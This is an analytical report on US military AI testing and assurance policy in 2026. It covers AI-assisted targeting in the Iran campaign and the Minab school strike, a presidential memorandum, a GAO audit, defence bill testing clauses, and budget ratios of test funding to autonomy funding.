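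The January 2026 AI strategy changed written policy more clearly than the 2025 staff cuts did, and the argument about an AI race is one of the stated reasons for the change. It is still only a strategy, and the Air Force planned a separate document on how to carry it out. Its effect on testing will depend on how much evidence commanders consider enough.

### AI targeting in the Iran campaign

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, which Palantir supplies, combines intelligence from many sources. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first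 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

Very little is public about how anyone tested these tools beforehand. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the latest public figures date from 2024, when evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Air Force Times reports that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

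These figures are weak evidence about the targets chosen in 2026, because they measure how well software recognised objects in 2024, and it may have improved since. They also do not cover Claude, a language model that does different work. Multiplying the 40% error rate by 1,000 targets would not give a reliable count of mistaken targets, because analysts and commanders also review targets and much of the information comes from other sources. The figures do show that the Pentagon can compare AI with human analysts on the same task. Repeating that comparison with the 2026 software would be far more informative.

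Pentagon doctrine also requires positive identification of a target, an estimate of harm to civilians, and legal review before a commander approves a strike. The pace of the campaign does not by itself show that people rushed these steps. A single team checking a thousand targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, while fifty teams working in parallel would have 72 minutes. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth unless the Pentagon releases staffing figures or review times. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

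Past testing does not guarantee safety either. In 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Patriot had been tested for decades. Its operators had learned to trust its automatic mode and had no way to question it when its assumptions failed. Tests of targeting software therefore need to include cases where the software is wrong and users have to notice.

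The January strategy probably had little effect on testing before the campaign, which began only 50 days after Hegseth signed it. Michael said in March that sensitive commands were already using AI models under contracts from the Biden administration. If officials tested those models too little, they probably made most of the relevant decisions earlier, before the rules changed.

### The Minab school strike

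On the first morning of the campaign, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, recorded at least 157 deaths, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182.

The Pentagon investigated, but it had not formally released its findings more than 120 days later, the Associated Press (2026) reported in July. The press reported preliminary findings in March. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the US military appeared to have carried out the strike, probably because of an intelligence error. Officers had drawn up the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Middle East Eye. Middle East Eye also reported that a UN fact-finding group had opened its own inquiry.

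Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official attributed the later delay to a need for further examination, saying the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, according to CNN reporting carried by KEYT. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cited three CNN sources who said officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times identified two central failures: others missed an analyst's note, and computer systems did not share information.

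None of these accounts traces the strike to an error by an AI model. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the Pentagon's AI testing, but they also conclude that the evidence so far points to wider failures in the targeting system. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the reported use of old intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The people planning an attack have a duty to take those precautions whatever software they use.

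The reported failures still matter for how the Pentagon tests AI, because a model can only work with the information it receives. A test of how well software recognises buildings would not show whether a warning in one database reaches the officer using another. To find such a fault, testers have to run the whole targeting process, for example by planting an outdated record and checking whether anyone catches it before approval.

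## New orders on AI assurance, June to December 2026

On 5 June 2026, five months after Hegseth listed testing among the "blockers" to military AI, President Trump signed an order that calls for both faster adoption and rigorous testing. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others with a national security role. It replaces a memorandum from the Biden administration and sets deadlines in September and October 2026 for new rules and test methods.

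### Adoption and assurance in one order

The memorandum has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models available "without delay". The public text sets no deadline like the Pentagon's 30 days. Adaptation means using commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers. Accountability makes commanders responsible for lawful use.

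For assurance, the memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires agencies to carry out testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It defines all four qualities, and the table applies each definition to the drone that has to recognise armoured vehicles.

| Quality | Definition in brief | A possible test of the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Repeated passes over a range in the specified weather |
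| Robustness | Keeps up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Passes in snow or fog, or against new camouflage |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour towards set objectives | Tell it to ignore one type of vehicle and check that it does |
| Controllability | People can monitor it and take corrective action | Have an operator break off a mistaken attack |

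The memorandum defines robustness more broadly than the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which requires testers to check it only against a weapon's design requirements. Under the memorandum, testers would also have to find out how a weapon performs outside its intended conditions. But the memorandum sets no minimum performance for those conditions, so a programme office could test a drone in fog, record a poor result and still call it robust enough.

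Part of the assurance pillar requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It protects troops from losing a tool during a mission, but the tool may still make errors, such as mistaking a lorry for an armoured vehicle.

The memorandum's opening section uses the race argument as a reason to adopt AI faster. It says that competitors have deployed military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", while earlier administrations slowed American adoption with "undue bureaucracy". The AI commission made a similar complaint about Russia in 2021, but neither document proposes that the United States be as careless as its rivals.

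Experts disagree about how much the memorandum changed. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks it treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. In the same article, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change from the Biden memorandum but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the new one. EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), though that criticism is not about weapons testing.

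Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reports that the new memorandum keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability but drops several layers of review before deployment. The White House also ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, and that policy could restore some of the dropped reviews.

Nguyen also points to a change in who does the testing. The Biden administration had sent the newest commercial models to NIST, the civilian standards institute, for voluntary testing. The Trump memorandum moves testing inside the national security agencies. They can test models on secret data and realistic missions, which a civilian institute might find difficult. But the agencies also want to use the models, so they have more reason than an outside tester to accept a weak result.

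The memorandum has no rule for cases where adoption and assurance conflict. If a tester wants three more weeks of trials and a project leader wants to field the software now, the tester can cite the assurance pillar and the project leader can call the trials an unnecessary barrier. The tester has a better argument than under Hegseth's January strategy, because a presidential memorandum outranks that strategy and this one requires the Pentagon to bring its policies into line. But the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, and it leaves the Pentagon's waiver board in place.

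The memorandum sets firmer limits on one kind of exception than the January strategy did. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but an agency head may grant an exception of up to one year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". The agency must report each exception to the White House within 30 days. The January strategy set no time limit or reporting duty for the waiver board.

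### Four duties and their deadlines

Four of the memorandum's orders bear directly on testing.

| Duty | Who is responsible | Deadline | What had to happen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09 and review it every year | Secretary of Defense | 3 September | Issue the new text |
| A computing roadmap that should include an AI test range | The President's science adviser and budget director | 3 September | Develop the plan |
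| Standard TEVV methods | Secretary of Defense, through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | Submit them to White House officials |
| A joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of Defense and NSA director | 3 October | Submit it to White House officials |

Only the directive had to be issued by its deadline. Officials could meet the deadlines for the roadmap, the test methods and the strategy without publishing anything, and some of the methods may be classified. It is unconfirmed whether they delivered any of the three, and a lack of published documents would be weak evidence that they had not.

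The choice of the NSA suggests that the new test methods may focus on security. The agency specializes in protecting systems and breaking into them, and the memorandum calls for methods suited to "high-security AI systems". Under the memorandum, the joint strategy is meant to keep important AI systems confidential, intact and available. Testers need such methods against data poisoning, but the methods would not measure how often an uncorrupted drone makes mistakes.

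The memorandum does not mention the independent test office or its December 2024 manual on AI. That manual left out generative AI and reinforcement learning, so the NSA's methods would be most useful if they covered those two areas. If they repeated what the manual covers, testers could face two sets of instructions for the same drone.

The test range is also still a plan, because building it depends on money from Congress. Since it is part of a computing roadmap, it will probably be a secure facility for running models, not a place to fly drones. It could help testers evaluate language models on secret data, but it would do little about the shortage of physical ranges that affected Replicator.

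### The missing rewrite of Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon appears not to have published a revised Directive 3000.09 by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. No draft appears to be public either, so the new clauses cannot yet be compared with the 2023 text. The Pentagon may still be writing the revision or may have finished it without releasing it. Without a replacement, the 2023 rules on testing, senior review and waivers remain in force.

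The race argument probably did not prompt the rewrite. According to Horowitz, people already expected an update, and the pace of technical change made one sensible. He suggested that the Pentagon could also make the text easier for the public to understand. The contents of the update were unknown when he wrote.

Small Wars Journal speculated that the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk uses while keeping a human "in the loop" for lethal ones. The 2023 directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, with senior approval, allows weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Requiring a person to approve every lethal attack would therefore be stricter than the current policy.

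The definitions may matter as much as the testing rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Suppose a drone picks out a vehicle and gives its operator five seconds to confirm the attack. If the operator has "selected" the target, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, but if the drone has selected it, top officials must approve the weapon twice. The drafters could move many weapons in or out of review by settling such cases differently, without changing the review procedure.

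The memorandum requires the new directive to be consistent with all four pillars. A drafter could comply by citing the adoption pillar to widen the exemptions from senior review, or by citing the assurance pillar to require more retesting after a model changes.

Annual review would be a large change, since more than 10 years passed between the first directive and its 2023 replacement. More frequent updates could help the rules keep up with AI, but they could also change the requirements for a weapon partway through a three-year development. Officials might approve development under one version and fielding under another, so testers would need to know which version's standard applies.

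The Pentagon did issue other guidance during these months. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in November Hegseth issued guidance on reforming lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, and then a corrected version. Two documents are too few to show that officials put speed ahead of assurance, especially since a directive covering all autonomous weapons is probably harder to agree on.

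### GAO's audit of Responsible AI

On 14 October 2026 GAO published an audit of how the Pentagon was carrying out its Responsible AI guidance. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the audit in 2024, before the new administration took office. GAO examined the guidance and selected AI projects, and spoke to officials at the CDAO and elsewhere.

The CDAO told the auditors that the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. A use is a specific scenario in which someone employs AI, such as finding objects in drone video. One weapon programme could contain several uses and an office tool could count as another, so this number cannot be compared with the 173 programmes on the independent test office's oversight list.

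Nearly half of the 64 tasks in the 2022 Responsible AI Pathway were unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). Those tasks may account for more than half of the work, because some tasks are much harder than others. One of the first tasks the Pentagon completed was to have its services and agencies name or hire Responsible AI leads, and naming a lead takes less work than building a test tool.

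The Pentagon's main council for coordinating this work also went months without meeting, Bureaucracy Times reported. Under the Pathway, the CDAO writes guidance and each service and agency carries it out, so they need somewhere to settle disagreements, such as over who secures testers' access to training data. GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's responsibilities and set how often it must meet.

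The CDAO's Responsible AI division had filled only three of its 10 posts by February and was unlikely to get more staff, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division's job included building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. Three people for 378 uses is one for every 126, and a full staff of 10 would have had about 38 each. The services do most of the work on individual projects but depend on the division for advice.

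GAO also surveyed 10 officials, each from a different AI project. The projects included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the six tenets in Hicks's 2021 memorandum. But four officials said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

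The answers about requirements matter because a drone can pass every required test and still be dangerous if its requirements set no limit on misidentified vehicles. Some of the projects were early enough that their teams still had time to fix their requirements.

The answers about monitoring are more worrying. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets came from a memorandum and were not binding rules. But the independent test office's 2024 manual is binding, and it requires a monitoring plan for every AI-enabled system it covers. If any of the three projects falls under the manual, either the official did not know about a mandatory plan or the project did not have one yet.

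Six officials reported that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Finding such risks is one purpose of testing, although NPR presents the reports as a cause for concern. The other four teams may have had safe systems, or they may not have looked hard enough. It would be more useful to know what the six teams did about the risks they found.

The GAO survey covered only 10 projects, so it is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are across the Pentagon. Even if GAO had chosen the projects at random, three "don't know" answers out of 10 would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65%. The survey also relies on officials' accounts of their projects, without an independent check of the systems' performance.

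The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to clarify the council's role and address the staff shortage. It had not carried them out by 22 October, eight days after GAO published the audit. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to act on earlier recommendations about similar problems.

### Delays that began before the speed policy

The emphasis on speed since 2025 cannot explain all the unfinished tasks. The Pentagon published the Pathway in 2022 and had more than two years to work on it before the change of administration. In November 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) found that the CDAO was overdue in writing an AI policy and a plan to carry out the 2023 adoption strategy. Without these documents, the rest of the Pentagon was unsure what the CDAO was responsible for, and the CDAO and the chief information officer's staff were confused about their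 roles.

The shortage of skilled people is also an old problem. In an earlier audit, GAO recommended that the Pentagon set a timetable for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce. In August 2024 the Pentagon planned to label AI jobs in its personnel records by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish the work. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in September 2025. Without a full count of its AI specialists, the Pentagon will struggle to work out how many testers it lacks.

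The speed policy may still explain why the Pentagon did not catch up on its Responsible AI tasks. Hegseth's January strategy requires monthly reports on how quickly the lead AI projects deploy, but sets no such schedule for those tasks. A manager with too few people would reasonably work first on what superiors check every month. However, GAO's published findings do not include the number of tasks unfinished at the start of 2025, so they cannot show whether progress slowed after that.

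GAO's audit also mildly frames AI as a race. GAO begins with adversaries' heavy investment in AI, then argues that the Pentagon must act responsibly so that troops can adopt AI "quickly and confidently". The 2022 Pathway also argued that trust speeds adoption. The Pentagon thus accepted in principle that assurance helps it move faster, but it badly understaffed the division meant to build that trust.

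### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

While the division stayed small, the Pentagon began building a much larger organization to get drones into service. In a memorandum reported in July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems (Williams (2026), in *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would have "service-like authorities", powers that usually belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force.

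*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memorandum of 30 November. The memo requires the team building the command to discuss its proposed purchasing powers with Congress by 31 December and send Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities".

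Vincent's account of the memorandum mentions no arrangements for testing. This may be because the document is only one page, but the schedule includes deadlines for career fields, purchasing powers and a commander. Decisions about purchasing powers will affect who tests what the command buys. The longer the team waits to plan testing, the less time the command will have to hire testers and reserve ranges before October.

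The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a similar organization in June, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, in section 917 of its defence bill. According to PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an online summary of the bill, its commander would be the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. The commander could also buy limited amounts of test and prototype equipment, up to $20 million per contract.

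There are good reasons to let the command run these tests. It could apply the same methods to drones from every service, and its own forces would suffer if the drones failed. It could also test drones from different services together, which was difficult under Replicator. However, giving it this job would end the separation between buyers and operational testers. If one commander bought drones, tested them and had a deadline to get them into units, a bad test result would count against the commander's own programme.

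The purchasing limit would also affect how much evidence the tests produce. A Switchblade reportedly costs about $100,000, and at that price $20 million would buy about 200 munitions. If every trial destroyed one, testers would need 299 to show 99% reliability. Cheaper drones or a second contract would ease the problem.

Creating a combatant command of this kind requires a law. The November memorandum says that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This would probably let him give the command many of the testing decisions that Pentagon policy governs, which cover most small drones. It would not let the command take over the independent test office's legal role in approving test plans for major programmes.

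### Testing clauses in the defence bill

Congress worked on its own rules for autonomous weapons during the same months. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defence bill by 18 votes to nine on 10 June (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a bill that supports lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but would also put rules for testing it into law.

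The committee's bill would write Directive 3000.09's review process into statute and add criteria for testing. The independent test office would have to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough to minimize failures. Operators would need a way to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A tester could use those records to find out whether a drone attacked a lorry because of its shape, its heat or the road it was on.

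If the review were put into law, neither the waiver board nor a rewritten directive could set it aside. But the independent test office, which has lost about half of its civilian posts, would also need enough people to do the additional work.

The bill would also create a repository for reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses happen more often than accidents, so testers who collect reports of both are far more likely to discover a fault before it kills someone. Suppose a drone attacks a wrong target once in 1,000 missions, and an operator has to stop a wrongful attack once in 100. Over 300 missions, testers would have about a 26% chance of seeing at least one wrongful attack, but a 95% chance of seeing at least one near miss.

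The House committee's version required the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but left more of the decisions to the department. A separate bill by Senator Adam Schiff, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4697* (2026), would set design and safety requirements even for semi-autonomous weapons, which do not need senior review.

Liang attributes the Senate's interest to unease about the administration's changes to AI policy, including the January strategy. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, likewise sees both committees' bills as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. If Liang and Field are right, the push for speed led some lawmakers to seek stronger testing rules than the Pentagon had before. The Senate committee's Republican majority accepted much of the text from a Democratic proposal, so the concern was not limited to one party.

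The House Armed Services Committee released the final bill on 8 December (Smith 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*), but it had not yet become law. Several sections in the research and testing title of the bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives 2026), address problems that auditors and others had described.

| Section | Subject | Problem it could address |
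|---|---|---|
| 212 | Deputy directors of the independent test office, and availability of its annual reports | Loss of senior staff; removal of links to old reports |
| 217 | A repository of test assets, and regional test hubs | Shortage of places to test |
| 218 | Changes to the alternative test pathway for certain programmes | Slow or unsuitable test procedures |
| 225 | Test and training corridors for small drones | Limits on flying in shared airspace |
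| 226 | Autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels | Unclear standards for drone boats |
| 238 | A ban on trainee pilots flying the T-7 until testing and corrections are complete | Use of an aircraft before its faults are fixed |

Section 217 could reduce demand for military test ranges. The House Armed Services Committee's explanation of an earlier version describes a central list of test facilities across the country, including those owned by states, universities and companies. A small drone programme could use the list to find an available site instead of waiting for a military range. The effect of section 218 depends on how much evidence the alternative pathway requires.

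The T-7 clause shows that Congress can directly require testing before use. It bars one named group of users from one named aircraft until testing is done. The headings in the research and testing title include no equivalent for autonomous weapons in general. The Senate committee had put its rules for those weapons outside the testing title of its bill, so their absence from this title of the final text does not show that negotiators dropped them.

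## What the budgets show

In fiscal 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would give the independent test office more work, while the Pentagon's April 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The request would also raise spending on test ranges and tools by 79% and provide $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), Replicator's successor, up from $225.9 million in 2026.

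Most of these figures come from the R-1, the Pentagon's annual list of research, development and testing accounts. The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025) lists the amounts requested for 2026. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists the amounts Congress enacted for 2026 and those requested for 2027.

The budgets combine annual appropriations from Congress with one-off money from reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget laws by a simple majority. According to the Office of Management and Budget, a 2025 reconciliation law provided $151.5 billion for defence. The Pentagon wants another $350 billion through reconciliation for 2027, which would require a new law.

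### Money for testing

The independent test office and the Test Resource Management Center each have their own budget lines for testing. The latter, called the range centre here, looks after the Pentagon's test ranges and develops new test equipment. For 2021 to 2023, the table includes only one line for each, taken from HigherGov's *Operational Test and Evaluation* and *Test & Evaluation Science & Technology*, so those rows understate the totals. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and a plus sign separates regular money from one-off money.

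| Fiscal year | Test office, main line | Test office, total | Range centre, research line | Range centre, total | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 113.1 | – | 171.9 | – | HigherGov |
| 2022 | 105.4 | – | 463.1 | – | HigherGov |
| 2023 | 133.6 | – | 968.7 | – | HigherGov |
| 2024, actual | 135.8 | 336.7 | 415.8 | 1,439.1 | Department of Defense R-1 |
| 2025, actual | 136.2 | 348.7 | 304.6 | 1,300.7 | Department of War R-1 |
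| 2026, request | 133.5 | 318.1 + 98.0 | 1,095.8 + 550.0 | 1,849.4 + 550.0 | Department of Defense R-1 |
| 2026, enacted | 151.5 | 336.1 | 961.1 + 713.0 | 1,958.2 + 963.0 | Department of War R-1 |
| 2027, request | 101.4 | 112.4 | 3,834.1 | 5,222.5 | Department of War R-1 |

The test office's budget barely changed from 2024 to 2026 and falls only in the 2027 request. The range centre's research budget line fell by 69% between 2023 and 2025, while Replicator's teams were short of places to test, and then grew more than fivefold in 2026. The 2025 speed policy cannot explain the 69% fall, most of which came under the Biden administration.

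The growth since 2025 supports the reformers' claim that they want more test capacity. In the 2027 request, the growth comes entirely from regular appropriations, so it does not depend on a new reconciliation law. But the R-1 does not separate AI from other technologies, and much of the increase may be for something else. The House Appropriations Committee's summary of its 2027 bill lists over $7.5 billion for "hypersonic weapons and test infrastructure" as a single item.

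A smaller line pays for oversight of developmental testing. It stayed between $35 million and $37 million from 2024 to the 2027 request.

The R-1 has no separate line for the CDAO's work on testing and assurance. The office's main development line fell from $330.3 million in 2025 to $14.1 million in 2026, while a neighbouring line called Alpha-1 grew from $48.5 million to $645.9 million. The Pentagon probably moved work from the main line to Alpha-1. Filling all 10 posts in the CDAO's Responsible AI division at $250,000 each would cost $2.5 million, or less than 0.2% of the $1.47 billion that the Pentagon wants for Alpha-1 in 2027. The division is therefore too small for its closure or a doubling of its size to be visible in these tables.

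### The reported cut of almost 80%

In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) put the cut to the test office's budget at "almost 80 percent". The office's total budget does not fall that far, even in the 2027 request, although some budget lines do.

In June 2025, a month after Hegseth's order, the Pentagon requested $318.1 million in regular funding for the office for 2026, 9% less than in 2025, plus $98.0 million in one-off funding for live-fire testing. Officials had probably prepared most of the request before the order. Congress then added $18.0 million to the office's main line. The Pentagon's plan for spending the 2025 reconciliation money includes nothing for the office, so it did not receive the one-off funding. That left $336.1 million for 2026, only 4% less than the year before.

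The large fall comes in the 2027 request, which is 67% below 2026 and 68% below 2025. The figure of almost 80% fits Hegseth's expected saving of $300 million as a share of the $377 million annual cost that CBS News reported. That cost is $28 million more than the office's own account held in 2025, so it may include money from other accounts. Cutting $300 million from the 2025 account would have left $49 million, less than half of the 2027 request.

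Live-fire testing loses the most, falling from $108.1 million to $11.0 million. Another line, worth $76.5 million in 2026, disappears. HigherGov's *Operational Test Activities and Analyses* describes that line's purpose as modernizing test policy and methods and fitting weapons into joint operations. The office still has to write test procedures for generative AI, so it would lose this money when it needs new methods. A new $9.0 million line for live-fire testing appears in a different account. Even if that line is counted as the office's money, the office's budget still falls 64% from 2026.

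The budget does not show whether the 2025 order saved money, because the R-1 lists authority to commit money, not money spent. Its "actual" figure for 2025 is identical to the enacted one, although the office lost most of its staff and contractors two-thirds of the way through that year. The office may also have left part of its 2026 money unused, since it had fewer people to manage contracts.

The 2027 request is the best evidence so far on whether the Pentagon is meeting section 904, the 2025 law that requires it to request enough money for the office to do its job. In 2024 the office had $1.27 million for each of the 265 programmes on its oversight list. If the list stays at 173 programmes, the 2027 request comes to $0.65 million each, so the shorter list does not account for the cut. To argue that the office now reviews programmes more cheaply, the Pentagon would have to explain how it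 can review each one with about half the money.

### Money for fielding

Replicator never had steady funding, which Defense One (2026) lists among the reasons it was struggling by 2025. The Replicator figures come from the Congressional Research Service and are again in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | What the money was for | Status | Amount | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Replicator | Request to move money from other uses | 300 | Congressional Research Service |
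| 2024 | Replicator | Enacted | 200 | Congressional Research Service |
| 2025 | Replicator | Request | 500 | Congressional Research Service |
| 2026 | DAWG | One-off money | 225.9 | Department of War R-1 |
| 2027 | DAWG | Regular request | 1,000 | Department of War R-1 |
| 2027 | DAWG | One-off request | 53,599.7 | Department of War R-1 |

The three Replicator sums add up to the $1 billion the Pentagon planned for its first phase, but only the $200 million is an enacted amount.

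About 98% of DAWG's 2027 request depends on a reconciliation law that Congress has not passed. The House Appropriations Committee's bill includes $1 billion for the group, the same amount as the request outside reconciliation. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the request in 2026, Congress had not passed a defence appropriations act for 2027.

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion into five parts: $16.9 billion for unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.5 billion for software that lets systems work together, and $4.3 billion for people and training. The overview calls it a "multi-year investment" but does not specify the number of years. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request consolidates "all unmanned efforts", including operations and sustainment.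 Some of the apparent growth since 2026 is therefore existing work under a new heading.

The Pentagon's stated total for drones and defences against them is larger still. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts it at $75 billion, including DAWG. ExecutiveGov reports more than $74 billion, triple the 2026 level, which implies about $25 billion in 2026. For AI, the Pentagon requests $46.0 billion for computing infrastructure in the mandatory overview, along with $2.4 billion for a partly classified deterrence effort and $500 million for the lead projects in the January 2026 strategy. In 2021 the AI commission put the Pentagon's yearly spending on AI research and development at $1.5 billion, though that figure covered a narrower range of work.

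The overview justifies the drone request with "lessons learned from recent conflicts", which points to Ukraine more than to a race with China. It justifies the lead AI projects with the need to "stay ahead of our adversaries". Neither passage connects the new money to the smaller request for the test office.

### Test money for every $100 of autonomy money

The ratio of test money to autonomy money depends heavily on what counts as autonomy. The narrow measure below counts only Replicator and DAWG. The wider one counts DAWG, the Defense Innovation Unit's fielding line and a line for common unmanned technology. The R-1 has no defence-wide line named after Replicator, and some of Replicator's money may have been in the unit's fielding line. Each cell gives dollars of test money for every $100 of autonomy money.

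| Fiscal year | Test office, narrow | Test office, wider | Range centre, narrow | Range centre, wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | At least 45 | – | At least 323 | – |
| 2024 | 168 | 55 | 720 | 235 |
| 2025 | 70 | 60 | 260 | 222 |
| 2026 | 149 | 17 | 1,293 | 146 |
| 2027, regular money only | 11 | 8 | 522 | 364 |
| 2027, with one-off money | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 |

There is no ratio for 2021 and 2022, before Replicator existed. The 2023 row uses a single test line for each organization.

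On the wider measure, which includes $1 billion of one-off money for the common unmanned technology line in 2026, the test office's ratio falls from 60 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The narrow measure misleadingly suggests a recovery in 2026, because it excludes that money and DAWG was new and small that year. If Replicator's money was outside the unit's fielding line and has to be added, the ratios for 2024 and 2025 drop to 41 and 32, but the 2026 ratio is still much lower.

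The ratio fell in 2026 because autonomy spending grew, since the office's budget shrank by only 4%. The 2027 request also cuts the office's budget, and the ratio would fall to 8 even if Congress provided none of the one-off money.

The range centre's ratio depends on that money. Without it, funding for test ranges and tools would gain on funding for autonomy in 2027. The money would instead leave test ranges and tools far behind, even though their budget would be four times as large as in 2025.

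The Pentagon's stated drone totals give the same result. The test office had about $1.36 for every $100 of drone and counter-drone money in 2026. The 2027 request would lower this to 15 cents, or to 55 cents excluding the one-off money. The range centre's figure would fall from about $12 to $7, or rise to $26 excluding the one-off money.

Dividing the test office's budget by the whole DAWG request for 2027 exaggerates the change, because the Pentagon may spend the money over several years. If the one-off part were spread evenly over five years, it would be $10.7 billion a year, and the test office would have about $1 for every $100 of DAWG money. That ratio is still far below the ratio for any earlier year in the table.

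### Testing that these lines leave out

Most test money is inside programme budgets. The Missile Defense Agency's main test line, for example, grows from $355.5 million in 2025 to $1.07 billion in the 2027 request. DAWG will also pay for tests. The mandatory overview mentions test activities in the $4.5 billion for collaborative software, and Bloomberg Government describes DAWG's job as testing and evaluating systems. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing takes 15% of development costs for guided weapons. At that rate, the software money alone would include $675 million for testing, six times the test office's request. A low ratio in the table therefore does not show that anyone will test drones less.

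A programme that pays for its own trials has an interest in the result, so it matters who checks them. More programme testing would give the independent office more to review.

The services could take over some of the scrutiny, but their dedicated budget lines for operational testing are small. HigherGov lists 2026 requests of $30.9 million for the Navy (*Operational Test and Evaluation Capability*), $13.9 million for the Air Force (*Initial Operational Test & Evaluation*), and $63.6 million for the Army (*Support of Operational Testing*), a total of $108.4 million. These lines would have to triple to make up for the $224 million that the independent office would lose in 2027. Between 2021 and the 2026 request, the Navy's line grew by 23% and the Air Force's by 34%, before adjusting for inflation.

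Classified programmes leave a larger gap in the evidence. Their research and development money would rise from $37.2 billion in 2026 to $58.7 billion in 2027. The $224 million would be less than half of 1% of the 2027 figure, so the classified budget could easily contain a replacement for the test office's money, or more autonomous weapons, without outsiders seeing it. But GAO found that the office's unclassified staffing also fell, which makes a full secret replacement less likely.

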